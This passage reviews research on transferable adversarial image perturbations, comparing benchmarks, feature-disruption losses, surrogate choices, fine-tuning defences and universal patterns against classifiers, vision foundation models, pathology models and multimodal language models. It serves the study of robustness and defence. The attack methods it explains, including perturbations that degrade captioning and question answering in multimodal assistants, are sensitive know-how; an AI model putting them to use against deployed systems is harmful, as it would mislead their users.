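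Each target also resized and cropped the images as it would in normal use, a step many earlier tests had left out. This weakened the attacks slightly. Under iterative FGSM from ResNet-50, resizing and cropping raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%.

Before comparing losses, Li and colleagues looked for the best way to compute and apply the gradients. The best combination they found adds noise to the image at each step, drops some patches of the perturbation, randomly resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. Like iterative FGSM, it computes only one gradient per step.

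The table shows the accuracy that each loss left on the targets, averaged over the ten surrogates. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Loss | Iterative FGSM | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 91.6 | 42.4 |
| FIA | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| NAA | 72.7 | 42.6 |
| Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack | 79.9 | 41.5 |

With iterative FGSM, all three feature losses did much more damage than the classification loss. With the stronger optimiser, FIA did much worse than the classification loss, NAA did about as well, and the third attack did better by less than a point. Lack of tuning does not explain this change, because Li and colleagues chose the settings for each method and surrogate on a separate set of images.

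The two label-free attacks did worse. With iterative FGSM, NRDM left average accuracy at 91.6%, the same as the classification loss, and the Feature Disruptive Attack left it at 94.7%. With the stronger optimiser, both did worse than the classification loss. When VGG-19 was the surrogate, NRDM left accuracy at 63.1%, compared with 48.3% for the classification loss. When the surrogate was EfficientNetV2-M, a newer convolutional network, the Feature Disruptive Attack left it at 89.5%, compared with 53.0% for the classification loss.

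So at least some of the advantage that earlier papers found for feature losses came from weak baselines. Random changes to the image may also explain part of it. FIA averages gradients over masked copies of the image. Li and colleagues examined three other attacks that average gradients over altered copies, and found that simple baselines with the same alterations and number of gradients did better. They did not run this test on FIA.

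### From convolutional networks to transformers

The 2023 benchmark also measured transfer in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. The next table shows the target models' accuracy after the skip gradient attack with the stronger optimiser. This label-based attack gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections.

| Target | Type | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
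|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 2.7 | 28.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 7.9 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Convolutional | 29.4 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | – | surrogate |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 47.6 | 28.8 |
| BEiT-B | Transformer | 36.8 | 15.6 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 47.7 | 23.3 |

Perturbations from ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of the two older convolutional networks to almost nothing but left the transformers with between 37% and 48%. ViT-B kept 48.3%, close to DeiT-B and Swin-B. Perturbations from ViT-B did less damage to the older networks and more to the transformers, and on average they lowered accuracy slightly more than those from ResNet-50.

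The two newer convolutional networks fell between these groups, so the choice of convolution or attention does not fully explain the difference. Training also matters, since BEiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B and DeiT-B but lost about 11 points more than either under the ResNet-50 attack.

Label-free generators were especially weak against transformers. The plain version of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained on ResNet-152, reduced accuracy to 19.2% on VGG-19 but only to 91.2% on ViT-B. The classification loss with the stronger optimiser, also on ResNet-152, reduced accuracy to 7.1% and 49.5% respectively. None of the seven generators compared lowered ViT-B's accuracy below 85%. This is strong evidence against the idea that ignoring labels is enough to make a perturbation general, at least for classifiers at a budget of 8.

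### The 2026 results

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested about 100 untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a perturbation budget of 16. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. By default, the new losses ran on top of MI-FGSM, with ten steps of 1.6. The attacks were tested against four normally trained convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3), four normally trained transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models, one of them adversarially trained.

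The next table gives success rates for some of the attacks, so higher numbers now mean more damage. The first two attacks and OPS use an ordinary classification loss. OPS applies random changes to both the image and the surrogate while computing gradients.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Visformer | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
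| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 12.6 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 41.1 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 52.7 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 44.6 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 43.7 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| LTP | 99.8 | 53.5 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 41.1 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

FIA beat MI-FGSM by 13 points on VGG-16 but did slightly worse on ViT and PiT (19.9% against 22.5% on PiT). A gap of about two points on 1,000 images is small, but FIA lost the advantage it had on convolutional networks. FIA weights features using gradients from the surrogate, ResNet-50, and the features that matter most to ResNet-50 may not be those that matter most to ViT.

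The newer feature attacks transferred much better. BFA and P2FA, which refine the weighting of features, fooled ViT three to four times as often as MI-FGSM did. LTP, the label-free generator, did slightly better. These results are considerably better than those from 2023, although the budget was twice as large.

LTP's results need some caution because the table for generators does not list their surrogates. The benchmark's default is ResNet-50, but the generator from Wu and colleagues, for example, was designed to use two transformers. LTP fooled each of the four convolutional networks on more than 98% of images, so its scores do not show which network it was trained on. If that network was VGG-16, its VGG-16 score does not measure transfer.

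On ViT, OPS did much better than even the best feature attacks, and two other label-based attacks also beat them, with success rates of 68.4% and 63.2%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack directly, because an attacker can combine them. Another limit of this comparison is that many recent attacks use more computation, because they compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at each step. Still, the results show that an attack doesn't need a feature loss to transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

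The benchmark does not include dispersion reduction, dispersion amplification, NRDM or the Feature Disruptive Attack. Most of the feature losses it includes use labels. The exceptions are LTP, the generator from Wu and colleagues, and the feature diversity attack. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether disrupting features helps at all than of whether an attack can work without labels.

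### Why Swin and Visformer were easier to fool than ViT

Every attack in the table fooled Swin and Visformer more often than ViT. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but it may be because these two models are more like convolutional networks. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges patches in deeper layers, so its grid shrinks like a convolutional network's. Visformer uses convolutions in its early stages. ViT keeps the same grid of patches throughout.

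The 2023 results make this explanation less convincing for Swin. Perturbations from ResNet-50 left Swin-B with almost exactly the same accuracy as ViT-B. The label-based attack from ResNet-152 also left them nearly equal, at 50.2% and 49.5%. If windows and a shrinking grid made a transformer easy to attack from a convolutional network, Swin-B should have lost more accuracy than ViT-B.

Ordinary mistakes can't explain much of the difference in the 2026 benchmark either. One attack fooled Swin on only 8.4% of images, so Swin's error rate without an attack was probably no higher, while MI-FGSM fooled it on 28.1%. The two benchmarks may have used versions of Swin with different sizes or training, and the 2026 paper does not specify its version. Testing several sizes of each model with the same training would help separate these possibilities.

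### The feature diversity attack with a ViT surrogate

Wang and colleagues also tested ten attacks designed for transformers, most of them with the benchmark's ViT as the surrogate. The feature diversity attack, which makes an image's tokens more alike, had the second-lowest average success rate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin | Average over all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature diversity | 40.4 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
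| Pay No Attention, with patch dropping | 47.3 | 64.2 | 53.6 |
| Self-ensemble with token refinement | 48.9 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Forward propagation refinement | 56.6 | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| LL2S | 76.8 | 92.7 | 75.6 |

LL2S, the strongest of the ten attacks, makes the surrogate's attention sparser and shuffles its attention heads, among other changes. The attack with the lowest average, 47.3%, focuses on uncertain attention and sensitive patches.

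Pay No Attention beat the feature diversity attack in this benchmark, whereas Gao and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests. The benchmark used a different version of Pay No Attention, which also drops random patches of the perturbation. The number of steps may have mattered too, since Gao and colleagues ran their attack for 30 steps and the benchmark's standard setting is ten.

The feature diversity attack was at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the label. A classification benchmark doesn't measure the benefit of working without labels, and these figures provide little evidence about the attack's performance on detection or segmentation. The table also has no result for plain MI-FGSM on ViT, so it doesn't show how much the attack gains over an ordinary loss.

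### How often the attacks really fooled the adversarially trained model

Nearly every attack had a success rate of about 40% to 50% on the adversarially trained model, regardless of how well it transferred to ordinary networks. As with iterative FGSM, the model would probably have made most of these errors without the attack.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the lowest success rate for any untargeted attack on this model was 38.4%. Attacks rarely correct a model's mistakes, so its error rate on clean images was probably no more than about 38%. That is close to the 39.1% that Wong and colleagues measured for the more accurate of their two models on a larger set of images.

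Suppose the model misclassified 380 of the 1,000 images before any attack and continued to misclassify them afterwards. The attacks then changed the following numbers of its 620 correct answers:

| Attack | Reported success rate | Correct answers changed | Share of the 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 26 | 4% |
| FIA | 41.1% | 31 | 5% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 31 | 5% |
| P2FA | 43.9% | 59 | 10% |
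| BFA | 44.6% | 66 | 11% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 229 | 37% |

If the true error rate was lower, all these attacks were somewhat more effective than they appear in the table. But unless the error rate was much lower, the feature attacks that worked so well on ordinary networks changed only a small share of this model's correct answers.

Targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, provide another check, because a model that makes an ordinary mistake will rarely choose the attacker's class. In the benchmark's targeted tests, every attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained model. Several of these attacks did far better against ViT. The best of these reached 41.5% on ViT and 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. In the untargeted MI-FGSM results, by contrast, the adversarially trained model seemed almost three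 times as easy to fool as ViT.

OPS was an exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 13.0% on ViT. It adds random perturbations while computing gradients, which may favour directions that also affect models trained to ignore small changes. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The adversarially trained model is fairly easy to fool when the attack uses the model's own weights. With a budget of only 2, PGD raised the error rate of the more accurate model from Wong and colleagues from 39.1% to 56.6%, an increase of over 17 points. LTP raised it by about 3 points with a budget eight times as large. The model is still sensitive to some small perturbations, but attacks built against an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly failed to find them. The models from Wong and colleagues are also ResNet-50s, so a difference in architecture cannot be the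 main reason those attacks failed.

### Defences that clean the image

The other defences show that this resistance depends on how the defence works. Three of them try to remove the perturbation before classification:

- HGD is a denoiser trained to keep a classifier's deep features close to those of the clean image.
- NRP is the purifier from *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, which learned from images attacked with feature distortion.
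- DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The fourth, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer.

| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 | 26.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 27.4 |
| BFA | 78.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
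| LTP | 97.3 | 69.8 | 26.0 | 29.4 |

HGD worked well against the two label-based attacks but failed almost completely against LTP. NRP was trained to remove feature distortion, yet both feature attacks, BFA and LTP, did more damage to it than MI-FGSM did, possibly because the distortions used in its training differed from theirs. NRP did much better against the generator from Wu and colleagues, which fooled it on only 15.3% of images.

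As with adversarial training, weak and strong attacks differed only slightly against randomised smoothing. Its base classifier is usually trained on noisy images, so both defences change what the network learns. The feature attacks were much more successful against HGD, which leaves the classifier behind it unchanged.

### Changing the surrogate

DRA (distribution-relevant attack) had the highest success rate on the adversarially trained model, at 70.8%. If the model misclassified 38% of clean images, DRA changed about 53% of its correct answers. DRA's success rate was 75.3% on ViT and 85.7% against randomised smoothing.

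DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images in each class. Following these gradients should then move an image away from the typical appearance of its class, not merely across one network's decision boundary. The attack still uses a label, but the result suggests that the choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of loss.

Adversarial training is another way to change the surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 networks and used four small ones as surrogates: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. They compared these with ordinary versions of the same four. The targets were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eight larger architectures.

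The attack was label-based. Like NAA, it averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, but it applies them directly to the pixels. The budget was 16. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images, with the clean figures calculated from the results for each target.

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
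| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Perturbations from ordinary surrogates removed 58% of the ordinary targets' accuracy but only 25% of the adversarially trained targets' accuracy. Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates removed 66% and 80%, respectively. The adversarially trained targets' higher error on clean images cannot explain the rise from 25% to 80%, because both sets of perturbations were tested on the same targets.

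Adversarially training the convolutional surrogates also made their attacks transfer better to a ViT-B, a transformer, that had no defence. Attacks from the three ordinary surrogates lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 52.4% on average, while attacks from their adversarially trained versions lowered it to 34.7%.

Ordinary surrogates still did better in 5 of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Three of these pairings involved closely related models, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. When the target closely resembles the surrogate, features specific to that model family help the attacker, and adversarial training may discard some of them.

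Awad and colleagues attribute the general pattern to what the networks learn. They mapped the pixels that most influenced an ordinary and an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied more on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. If adversarially trained networks all rely on the same visible parts of objects, a perturbation that disrupts how one network detects those parts should also harm the others.

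The explanation is plausible, but the maps are selected examples. All the adversarially trained networks used the same training method with a budget of 2, which may account for some of the similarity. A surrogate trained differently, or with a larger budget, might transfer less well to them.

These targets were also vulnerable to the right perturbation. Using the adversarially trained DenseNet-201's own weights and a budget of 5, PGD lowered its accuracy from 64.9% to 9.7% on the full ImageNet validation set. On the transfer images, perturbations from ordinary surrogates with a budget of 16 left the same network with at least 43.5% accuracy, but those from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 lowered it to 6.9%. The ordinary surrogates had more than enough budget, but they found perturbations that affected ordinary networks and that training had made this one largely resistant to.

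For ordinary targets, an attacker may not need a specially trained surrogate. In the 2023 benchmark, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 left other networks with 47.5% accuracy under iterative FGSM, far below the 87.8% left by an ordinary ResNet-50. With the stronger optimiser, the ordinary ResNet-50 did better, leaving 35.7% compared with 43.0% for the adversarially trained one. DRA also no longer led, leaving 51.1%. Li and colleagues did not include adversarially trained targets in this comparison, for which Awad and colleagues found the largest benefit.

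None of these tests combined an adversarially trained surrogate with a label-free feature loss. An experiment could run dispersion reduction on both versions of DenseNet-121 and test the resulting images on both kinds of target. This would show whether the method fails on adversarially trained models because of its loss or because its surrogates have learned different features from those models.

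## Attacks on shared foundation-model backbones, 2025

Other kinds of training besides adversarial training can make perturbations transfer poorly between networks with the same architecture. The clearest evidence comes from foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data for reuse as backbones in many tasks.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked 18 foundation models, all vision transformers trained without labels. They tested the perturbations on several heads attached to the attacked backbone, on fine-tuned copies of that backbone, and on other backbones. Earlier cross-task experiments mostly changed the task and the backbone together, so it was hard to tell how much of the damage depended on sharing a backbone.

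### Turning the backbone's output away

The attack acts on the backbone's output, f(x), and not on a middle layer. The attacker can choose the class token, the patch tokens or both. The loss is the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features, after subtracting an average:

L(x′) = cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ )

Here μ is the mean of the features over a set of training images. Lowering L turns the features away from their original direction, and at L = −1 they point the opposite way.

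Subtracting the mean can help because some features have nearly the same value for every image. Suppose the clean features are (10, 1) and the attacked ones are (10, −1), and the first value is always about 10. The cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the only informative value has changed sign. Subtracting a mean of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. In practice, centring helped the attack only a little. It lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% on one model and by at most half a percentage point on three others.

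The attack runs for 50 steps with a budget of 8. The published algorithm starts from the clean image, where the gradient is zero, as it is for NRDM, so the program probably adds noise first or relies on rounding errors. Pulfer and colleagues also fix the PSNR at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 2.5.

### Relative efficiency

To compare damage across tasks, Pulfer and colleagues divide the drop caused by the feature attack by the drop caused by an attack on the task's own output:

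relative efficiency = 100 · (attacked score − clean score) / (score under the task's own attack − clean score)

DINOv2's small version, ViT-S, classified 96.3% of PASCAL VOC images correctly. Attacking the class token lowered this to 7.9%, and attacking the classifier's output lowered it to 0.0%. The relative efficiency of the class-token attack, which is its accuracy drop divided by the output attack's, is 88.4 / 96.3, or 92%.

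The next table gives the results for ViT-S, with relative efficiency in brackets.

| What the attack disrupts | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3 (0%) | 81.4 (0%) |
| Class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
| Classifier's output | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| Segmentation output | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |

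Attacking the patch tokens harmed both tasks almost as much as attacks with access to the heads did. The loss doesn't use the heads, so the same perturbed image works for both tasks. This directly tests the second meaning of "task-agnostic", that one image harms several tasks on one backbone, and the attack clearly passes.

Ordinary distortion can't explain the damage, since heavy JPEG compression left accuracy at 95.8% and mIoU at 81.2, and a strong blur left them at 94.5% and 80.3.

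The feature attacks have a less clear advantage over attacks on a task's output. The segmentation attack harmed classification much less than the feature attacks did, but the classification attack harmed segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did. On the larger ViT-B, the classification attack did more harm, leaving an mIoU of 14.1 versus 23.5 for the class-token attack. Much of the feature attacks' benefit therefore comes from targeting the patch tokens rather than the class token.

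The segmentation scores may also overstate how well the classification attack works. In the example pictures, the attack changed only the objects' labels and left their outlines almost unchanged. A wrong label lowers mIoU even when the model outlines the object correctly.

### Retrieval, captions and questions

The same method worked on other tasks that used the attacked backbone. In a test of finding photographs of the same Oxford building, ViT-S's score on the easy queries fell from 82.1 mAP to 0.6 under attack, and the largest DINOv2 model's score fell from 85.2 to 7.4.

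Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, which combines the SigLIP image encoder with a language model. They computed the perturbation on the encoder alone. The CIDEr score for captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4. In question answering, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers.

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions probably fell less because a model can guess about half of the answers correctly and infer others from the wording. The same feature damage can therefore affect scores very differently depending on what the head has to produce. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found that a plain feature attack on a shared CLIP backbone changed only about half of a detector's correct judgements about whether images were real or synthetic, roughly as many as random guessing would change.

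### Transfer between 18 backbones

The transfer test used each of the 18 models as the surrogate and the other 17 as targets, which makes 306 pairs. The models came from seven training methods, including these four:

- MAE hides most of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct them.
- MSN learns to give a partly hidden image the same features as the full one.
- iBOT combines the prediction of hidden patches with learning to match another network's output.
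- I-JEPA predicts the features of missing regions, without reconstructing their pixels.

All the models except DINOv2 were trained on ImageNet photographs, and several were the same size and used the same patches. If a similar design and the same photographs were enough to produce features with the same weaknesses, perturbations should have transferred often between them.

The attacks rarely transferred between models. Pulfer and colleagues found moderate transfer between some models, mainly to DINO and MSN, but no clear pattern that would explain it. Transfer was somewhat more likely between models of different sizes that shared a training method, but even then it was inconsistent.

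Attacks on a task's output transferred about as well overall as the feature attack, which ignores the task, and did better for some model families, including MAE and I-JEPA.

### How much depends on the small perturbation

These transfer results might reflect the attack's settings more than the features. Lu and colleagues found that dispersion reduction worked across tasks and backbones, but they allowed every pixel to change by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale. If every pixel uses that full budget, PSNR is about 24 decibels, and the typical change is more than six times as large as at 40 decibels. The attack on the 18 models also used none of the usual aids to transfer, such as momentum or random changes to the image.

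A smaller experiment in the supplement raised the distortion to 32 decibels, a typical pixel change of about 6.4. It also added MI-FGSM and SIA, which applies random transformations to separate blocks of the image when computing gradients. The surrogate was iBOT's ViT-B, and the targets were ViT-B models trained in other ways. The table gives classification accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, with clean scores from a separate test of the same models.

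| Attack | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD on features | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD on the classifier's output | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| MI-FGSM on features | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| MI-FGSM on the classifier's output | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA on features | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| SIA on the classifier's output | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

With SIA, the feature attack cut the accuracy of MSN and MAE by about four-fifths and that of DINOv2 by more than half. So transfer was rare in the main test at least partly because the attack was weak. Differences in training method make transfer harder but don't prevent it.

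Whether the attack targeted features or the output mattered much less than which transfer aid it used. Attacking the output worked better with PGD and MI-FGSM, by 2 to 12 points, while attacking the features worked better with SIA, by 3 or 4 points. This experiment covered only classification, so it doesn't show whether attacking features would have a larger advantage when the target's task also changes.

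Random transformations can also help the defender. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image can weaken their attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that perturbations harm models that answer questions about images mostly through the vision encoder. Strong random transformations of the image raised the attacked models' performance from near zero to about the level of models with adversarially trained encoders. The attacker here knew the model's weights but not that the user would transform the image. An attack that averages over transformations, as SIA does, might be harder to remove.

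### Fine-tuned copies of the same backbone

Developers often adapt a public backbone to their own task. In full fine-tuning, they let every weight change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them:

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are narrow matrices that contain the only new weights. In ViT-B, for example, an attention matrix W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, as in these experiments, B and A together have 12,288, about 2% as many.

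Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ImageNet and attacked them with perturbations computed on the public versions. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Model and attack | Only the head trained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2, classifier's output | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE, features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE, classifier's output | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
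| MSN, features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN, classifier's output | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gave little protection, while full fine-tuning made the attacks far less effective. A target can therefore start from the attacker's exact weights and still resist the perturbation. The comparison omits the fine-tuned models' clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much damage the attacks still did. Attacks on the classifier's output did at least as well as the feature attack against every LoRA and fully fine-tuned model, probably because the targets still classified ImageNet photographs.

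### The Downstream Transfer Attack

An earlier paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion about full fine-tuning. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, lowered the average cosine similarity between each clean token and its attacked counterpart:

L = (1/n) · Σₜ cos( Fₖ(x)ₜ, Fₖ(x′)ₜ )

where Fₖ(x)ₜ is token t at layer k and n is the number of tokens. They found that the more this similarity fell, the better the perturbation transferred to a fine-tuned copy, whichever layer they attacked. The attack uses this to choose its layers for each image:

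1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, keep the result and stop.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack every layer from one-third of the network's depth onwards, all at once.
3. Find the four layers where the similarity is lowest, then start once more and attack only those.

The most vulnerable layers depended on how the backbone was trained. In 12-layer models, they were layers 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg, which was trained with labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE's later layers depend heavily on the early ones because it learns to reconstruct pixels. In the layer sweep on DINOv2, by contrast with DINO, attacking the middle layers was least effective, so the best layer to attack may differ even between related models.

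The main tests used a budget of 10 and ten classification datasets, including CIFAR-10, house numbers and fine-grained sets of birds, cars and aircraft. The published success rates include images the model already got wrong without an attack, so the next table converts them to accuracy and adds the accuracy on clean images. Each entry is a mean over the ten datasets and three backbones. AdaptFormer, like LoRA, freezes the backbone and trains small added modules. The PAP attack adds the same fixed pattern to every image.

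| Fine-tuning | No attack | PAP | NRDM | Downstream Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.8 | 49.3 | 17.5 | 6.9 |
| LoRA | 85.8 | 36.8 | 14.2 | 4.8 |
| AdaptFormer | 83.9 | 33.5 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

Full fine-tuning gave almost no protection here. Even NRDM, the feature attack from 2018, removed about four-fifths of the fully fine-tuned models' accuracy.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 352 classifiers built on 21 public backbones, both convolutional networks and transformers. Their attack lowers the cosine similarity of the backbone's features without subtracting a mean. It was nearly as successful as attacks that used the target's own weights, whether the developers had tuned the whole network or only the last layers.

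They also report that their attack beat a strong attack that queries the target without knowing its weights. That comparison is weak because they allowed the other attack only ten queries per image, but note elsewhere that such methods need 1,000 to 100,000.

### Why the fine-tuning results disagree

The size of the perturbation probably explains part of the disagreement. In the later stages of the Downstream Transfer Attack, each step can change a pixel by about 5, so a pixel can reach the limit of 10 in two steps. If every pixel reached that limit, PSNR would be about 28 decibels, and the typical change would be four times as large as at 40 decibels.

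The amount of retraining may also matter. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, while most of the datasets in the other two papers are much smaller. Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to change a network's features less.

Results for individual datasets suggest that the new task can also affect how well an attack works. House numbers look very different from most ImageNet photographs. After full fine-tuning to read them, DINO made errors on only 37.1% of images under the Downstream Transfer Attack, compared with 78.0% after LoRA and 90.3% after AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning can evidently change the vulnerable features when the new task requires it. None of the three papers varied perturbation size, dataset size and task separately, so the relative importance of these factors is still unclear.

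Zheng and colleagues also compared the features of the original and fine-tuned models directly. The two models' tokens were more alike for an attacked image than for a clean one. The perturbation seems to push both models towards similar features, even where fine-tuning has made them process clean images differently. The models were more alike after LoRA or AdaptFormer than after full fine-tuning, which is consistent with the greater vulnerability of models adapted with those two methods.

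The attack was less destructive on other tasks. It lowered the mAP of a detector built on MAE from 51.5 to 35.6, although it perturbed only a 448 by 448 pixel region in one corner. It lowered the mIoU of a segmentation network from 48.1 to 15.5. PAP's fixed pattern was nearly as effective, lowering the scores to 35.7 mAP and 17.5 mIoU, while NRDM lowered them only to 45.8 and 24.0. PAP benefits from MAE's weak early layers because it attacks shallow features, whereas NRDM attacked a later layer.

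Adversarially training the original backbone protected the models derived from it much better than ordinary fine-tuning did. When the backbone was trained to resist perturbations of up to 8, the derived models' error rate under attack, including ordinary mistakes, stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA.

### Many surrogates instead of one

Using many surrogates can make an attack transfer much better between encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 CLIP-type encoders to compute one fixed pattern, with a budget of 12, that lowers the cosine similarity between an image's clean and attacked embeddings.

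Running all 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the attack picks a few each time, favouring those that the current pattern fools least but also trying ones it has seldom used. With a pool of 16, this rule was only slightly more effective than choosing encoders at random.

The table shows the percentage of the clean score that the pattern removed. The classification figures are averages over eight datasets and nine encoders outside the pool. The other columns are for COCO captioning by two systems that combine a CLIP-type encoder with a language model.

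| Surrogates in the pool | Classification | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 52.9 | 24.2 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 29.6 |

Combining surrogates helped a great deal here, whereas Lu and colleagues gained almost nothing by combining three classifiers. The pool of 64 surrogates varies far more in size, architecture and training data. It also closely resembles the targets, since every target encoder learned to match pictures with text. The result is good evidence that the attack transfers across architectures and tasks when encoders are trained this way, but the experiment didn't cover encoders trained in other ways.

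With only one surrogate, the feature loss had no clear advantage. An earlier fixed pattern, designed to fool image classifiers, cut the same encoders' classification score by 50.8%, slightly more than the pattern made with a single CLIP surrogate. Patterns from convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on transformers, but patterns from transformers could fool convolutional encoders.

Similar training may also explain the strong transfer in medical imaging. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one pattern on UNI2-h, a transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. With a budget of 20, the pattern lowered UNI2-h's accuracy at identifying nine tissue types to 12.3%, close to guessing. It also lowered Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-Gigapath's from 96.4% to 48.7%, although the attacker used neither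 model to compute it. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

To improve transfer, Wang and colleagues randomly hid parts of the input and dropped attention when computing gradients. Removing these steps made the attack stronger on UNI2-h but weaker on the other models. All seven models in the study were vision transformers for pathology, and the only task was tissue classification. The experiment is therefore evidence that models for one kind of image share weaknesses, but it doesn't test whether the attack works on other tasks.

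Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, offer an explanation for why attacks transfer poorly between encoders. They compared the image patches that are most important to different models. The top 20% of patches for SigLIP and a large CLIP model had an overlap of 0.156, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. With a smaller CLIP model, the overlap was 0.095. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by about 0.11, so the encoders' agreement was close to chance.

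Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate the perturbation on regions that match a written description of the image, and report better transfer to both open and commercial models. Their attack needs a caption and a text encoder, so it is less simple than one that uses a purely visual feature loss. Attacks may still transfer by other means when importance maps overlap little, since a pattern made with the pool of 64 surrogates worked on both SigLIP and CLIP encoders.

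## Attack transfer as a measure of similarity between networks

Proponents of feature disruption attacks expect them to transfer between networks because they think networks compute similar features. Other researchers use transfer to measure how similar two networks are.

### Similarity by Attack Transferability

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, proposed a score called SAT. To compare networks A and B, they take the images that both classify correctly and attack each image twice, once with A's weights and once with B's. If p(A→B) is the share of A's attacked images that B misclassifies, and p(B→A) is the reverse, the score is

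SAT(A, B) = log( max{ s, 100 · [p(A→B) + p(B→A)] / 2 } )

The logarithm is natural, and s is a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. If A's images fool B 40% of the time and B's fool A 20% of the time, the score is log 30, or 3.4. The maximum is log 100, about 4.6.

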